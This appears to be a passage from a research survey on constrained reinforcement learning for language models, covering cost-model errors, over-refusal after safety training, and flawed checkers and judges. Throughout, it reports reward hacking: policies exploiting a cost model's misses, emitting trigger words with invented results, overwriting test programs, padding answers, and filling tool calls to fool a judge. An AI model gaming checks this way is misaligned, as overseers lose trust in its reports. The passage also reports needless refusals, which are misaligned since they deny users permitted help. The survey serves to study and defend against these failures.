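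The last two rows of the table give reason to doubt that the predictions themselves caused the improvement. Using a separate loss to train the model to imitate text helped even when the text was wrong for the situation, and random words from outside the task did even better, at 87.1 per cent. On the 8-billion-parameter model, imitating correct predictions led to collapse in two of three runs. All of these experiments used Qwen3 models and one design of prediction reward.

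Liu and colleagues had tried removing the division for tool calling, with a very different result. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as with GDPO, but it used the required format 0 per cent of the time. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. When the calls in a group are about equally good, the division magnifies differences in format. Without it, those differences stay small, which may be why the model did not learn the format.

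The two studies suggest that dividing by the group's deviation helps when a small reward should have more influence and hurts when the developer kept it small on purpose. The multiplier is supposed to set how much influence a constraint has, and the division can override that setting.

A compromise is to stop the divisor from becoming too small. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, do this for a controller that manages the battery of a hybrid vehicle. They divide by the larger of the deviation and a floor, which is a small constant plus a fraction of the average size of the returns. This limits the advantages when all attempts score nearly the same, but it wouldn't fully solve Wang's problem. In a group of failed attempts, the returns consist mostly of the small reward, so the part of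 the floor based on their average size shrinks along with the coefficient. Only the constant would keep the reward small, and the developer would have to set it well above the variation the reward produces.

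## Can a model meet a constraint without serving its purpose?

A constraint can be as strong as its developer intended and still fail, because it limits a score rather than the harm or error the score is meant to measure. Training then favors responses that get an acceptable score for the wrong reason if they also earn more reward.

### Why training finds a constraint's errors

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible harmful responses and the cost model misses 20 of them. The constraint rules out the other 980. If one of the 20 earns more reward than any harmless response, the policy that earns the most reward within the constraint gives that response every time. All its responses to the prompt are then harmful, even though the cost model correctly flags 98 per cent of the harmful ones.

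A milder effect occurs even without a difference in reward. Training that removes the 980 and leaves the 20 makes the policy safer, but the cost model can't detect any of the harm that remains.

Training will concentrate on the harmful responses that the cost model misses only if they earn more reward than the responses the constraint allows. The policy must also produce them often enough for training to reinforce them, and they must share a feature the policy can learn. If the cost model instead erred at random each time it scored a response, every harmful response would pass 2 per cent of the time and none would be worth favouring.

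*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a model with a checker that accepted the correct answer and certain wrong ones. It kept the rate of false passes fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. The more prompts shared it, the more the model exploited it. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that the behavior spreads through shared parameters.

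A KL penalty weakens the concentration. Suppose the reference policy gives harmless answers 90 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0.6, and missed harmful ones 0.2 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1.0. If the multiplier is high enough to eliminate the remaining responses, the formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives

$$\frac{\text{missed}}{\text{harmless}} = \frac{0.002}{0.9}\,e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

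The missed responses make up 0.6 per cent of the policy's output when $\beta$ is 0.4, 11 per cent when it is 0.1 and 87 per cent when it is 0.05. The penalty helps less if the reference policy gives missed responses more often. If it gave them 5 per cent of the time, they would make up 75 per cent of the trained policy's output when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Does a falling multiplier protect the constraint?

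Training pushes a constrained score less hard than a maximised one, because the multiplier falls once the policy meets the threshold. In CS-RLHF, the cost then stops affecting the update, so training doesn't reward odd phrasing that the cost model scores as extraordinarily safe. Maximising the safety score would keep rewarding such phrasing.

This protection is complete only when the policy stays below the constraint's limit. If more reward means more harm, the policy ends up at the limit and the multiplier settles above zero. In the three-answer example, the multiplier settled at 1. A full answer had a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.5, so its reward minus the multiplied cost was 0.5, the same as for a careful answer.

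Suppose the policy learns a wording of the full answer that the cost model scores at 0. The policy switches to this version because it is worth 1.0. The recorded average cost drops to 0 and the multiplier falls, but the true average cost is 0.5, two and a half times the limit. A developer watching the multiplier would think the constraint was easy to meet.

The constraint doesn't reduce the pressure from the main reward either. As long as behaviour that the constraint fails to catch can earn a higher reward, training favours that behaviour, even if the constraint has little effect on training.

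### Did the cost model react to words or to meaning?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model responds to alarming words more than to context. In one of their examples, a user wants to obtain government data by deceiving people, and the language model refuses, calling the practice dangerous and unethical. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this refusal 0.70, which counted as unsafe, while their new classifier scored it 0.35, which counted as safe.

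They trained the classifier on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons. To test the two cost models on equal terms, they trained a version of it on the Safe RLHF data and scored 1,000 labelled test responses:

| Cost model | Safe responses flagged as unsafe | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| CS-RLHF | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

The old model's errors were all false alarms, which reduced helpfulness. Retraining removed 400 of them but introduced eight misses, which a policy can exploit.

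The old model gets only 57.8 per cent of responses right here, which is hard to reconcile with the test by Dai and colleagues, where the first-round cost model put 95.62 per cent on the correct side of zero. A badly placed threshold could produce this result, since the model flagged 956 of the 1,000 responses. In the published examples, it scored a harmless answer about picking a lock at 0.80 and a harmful one about evading surveillance at 0.84. The order is correct, but both scores are on the unsafe side.

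Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. They scored the Safe RLHF policy's responses with the old cost model and the new classifier. Human reviewers counted 221 appropriate answers to the harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals of the harmful ones. The old cost model's counts were only 18 and 14, while the new classifier's were 225 and 187. This fits the keyword explanation, but a misplaced threshold would again give a similar result. A more direct test would change the alarming words in a response while preserving its meaning.

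The human count also shows that the Safe RLHF policy had not learned to refuse everything that sounds dangerous. The policy learns from differences in cost, so it can still learn something useful from a cost model with a poor threshold.

Although Pandit and colleagues leave separating the new classifier from the new penalty to future work, their appendix already contains such a test. They trained four policies and gave each the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks. People judged the responses, as did WildGuard, a separate safety classifier:

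| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The classifier alone raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points, slightly more than the penalty did. Together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives one result for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

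Another test gives some evidence on whether the CS-RLHF policy had learned to exploit the classifier. Human experts judged 56 of the 898 CS-RLHF responses that the classifier accepted to be unsafe, or 6.2 per cent. For the Safe RLHF policy, which had trained against a different cost model, they judged 72 of 786 accepted responses unsafe, or 9.2 per cent. If the CS-RLHF policy had relied heavily on the classifier's errors, its accepted responses should have been unsafe more often than those from Safe RLHF.

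The classifier rejected 102 of the CS-RLHF policy's 1,000 responses, but 158 were unsafe, so it missed at least 56 of them, or 35 per cent. The version in the labelled test missed 1.5 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the training data and labelling differed, but they show why a cost model's accuracy on a fixed dataset may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained policy's responses.

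### Meeting a harm limit by refusing

A policy that refuses every request meets almost any harm limit, even if the cost model makes no mistakes. Full refusal is rare because developers also reward helpfulness, but safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety fine-tuning led Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B to resist more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts. Models also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that merely looked toxic. These mistaken refusals appeared early in training. The paper attributes them to the model processing the two kinds of prompt similarly, so that an update making it more likely to refuse one has nearly the same effect on the other. This was supervised training, so the figures don't measure what a learned multiplier would do.

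*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct labels may still reject harmless queries. The increase in false refusals can be small, however. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), adding a separate safety module raised false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 14.8 to 16.4 per cent, or four more prompts out of 250.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures harmful compliance and needless refusal together, since either one can improve at the expense of the other. A developer could apply the same idea in training with a pair of constraints:

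$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful prompts}}[c] \le b, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless prompts}}[f] \le a.$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the policy refuses and 0 if it answers. A policy that refuses everything has an average $f$ of 1 and fails the second constraint.

Whether a limit on false refusals serves its purpose depends on which harmless prompts are used to measure them. Suppose 5 per cent of these prompts sound dangerous and the rest are about cooking and travel. A policy that refuses every prompt that sounds dangerous and answers the rest has a false refusal rate of 5 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 5 per cent. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the limit separately to the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If the model can't distinguish these from harmful prompts, it can't meet strict limits on both false refusals and harmful answers, and the multipliers for both limits will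 keep growing.

The evidence for pairing comes from methods that use matched data, separate scores or a judge for needless refusals like CGPO's, not from a threshold of this kind. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) adds harmless training examples that share features with the harmful ones. In its tests, which included a version with reinforcement learning, there were far fewer needless refusals, and the success rate of attacks on one benchmark still fell from 84.55 to 9.70 per cent. Less closely matched examples made the model safer against attacks but increased refusals.

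*QA-LIGN* (2025) scores responses on separate principles. Its model had a false refusal rate of about 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for a model trained by DPO for 800 steps. Attacks on six general safety benchmarks succeeded about equally often against both models (18.72 per cent for QA-LIGN and 18.41 per cent for DPO), but attacks on HarmBench succeeded more often against QA-LIGN (51.78 per cent, compared with 43.04 per cent for DPO).

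### Passing a check without doing the task

Programmatic checks can also pass bad responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding errors to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO and compared the reward with the true share of correct answers.

Random errors by the checker slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted every answer containing a certain word, the effect depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 85.6 per cent with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when it accepted any answer containing "python".

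The models had learned whole styles of answering along with the words. Answers that opened with "Certainly" usually continued with sound arithmetic. Answers with "python" contained code that the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

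where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage under the exact checker. Common triggers with a negative value tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive value tended to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded, because the policy seldom produced them and correct answers earned more.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage. One version accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but led to worse results than accepting them on both, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers.

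These experiments maximised the checker's score. Constraints that require nearly every response to pass, such as the 99 per cent targets in the driving simulation, would similarly push the policy to exploit the checker's errors until it reached the target.

Studies of less artificial checks have found exploits too:

| Component | What the policy learned to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Give a stock opening instead of an answer | 94.26% of outputs |
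| Another judge model | Mostly leave the answer empty | 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed |
| Checker for logic puzzles | List the expected labels without finding the rule | Up to 74% of hard tasks for one model |

These figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which also includes cases where the policy did not exploit the errors. Incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on other tests, and the amount of wrong code that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. In another study, models could overwrite the program that tested their code, but only two of the eight learned to do so without earlier examples of cheating.

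Models can also exploit format and length. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that, when answering medical questions, gave the answer early without detailed reasoning or put the reasoning outside the required section. The paper adds penalties for both. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program could check exactly which of a model's stated reasons mattered. Training on a weakened version of this check reduced the true reward in every repeated run. The model also padded its responses, and an overall accuracy score concealed the padding.

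### When does a second check help?

A second check helps only if it catches harmful responses that the first one misses. If it independently misses 2 per cent of harmful responses, on average fewer than one of the 20 that passed the first check will also pass the second. But if it misses 12 of the same 20, those 12 will still pass. Going from 20 to 12 may not reduce harm at all, because the optimal policy stays the same if the harmful response with the highest reward is among the 12.

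Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judge models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent.

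A unanimous verdict was more reliable than a majority verdict, but far from certain to be right. The nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. A gate that required unanimity would therefore have been more accurate than any one judge, but it would have left out two-thirds of the pairs.

Using different models doesn't solve this by itself. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Both papers tested fixed responses. A policy in training could do more damage by learning which mistakes the judges share, just as policies can learn the shared errors of reward models.

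A different kind of check can be more useful than another judge of the same kind. During experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex text that led the judge to accept them. Adding a style check stopped this by catching what the judge missed. The paper does not report how often either check was wrong.

### Repairing a check or measuring around it

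Developers can also retrain a check on the responses that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this reduced a judge's false passes during training from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's errors had caused. A new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time. Safe RLHF also retrains its cost model in each round, but Dai and colleagues' results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

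Using an accurate checker occasionally helps in some cases. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker every tenth step was mostly enough to keep training from plateauing early, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

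With either remedy, the developer still can't tell whether the policy has found another error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, so a rising reward is not evidence of progress. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this if the same check does the scoring, as in the final safety test of Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead used a separate panel of stronger models to evaluate policies trained on medical and scientific questions. With a weak training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, the two rose together. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the strong judge didn't make up for a poor list of criteria. Judges that weren't given the list preferred the original model's answers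 on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

A separate judge can share the training judge's errors, so people need to read some responses too. They should start with accepted responses, because any unsafe responses that were missed will be among them. If 6.2 per cent of accepted responses are unsafe, as in the CS-RLHF test, a random sample of 50 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.2 per cent are unsafe, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 1,500.
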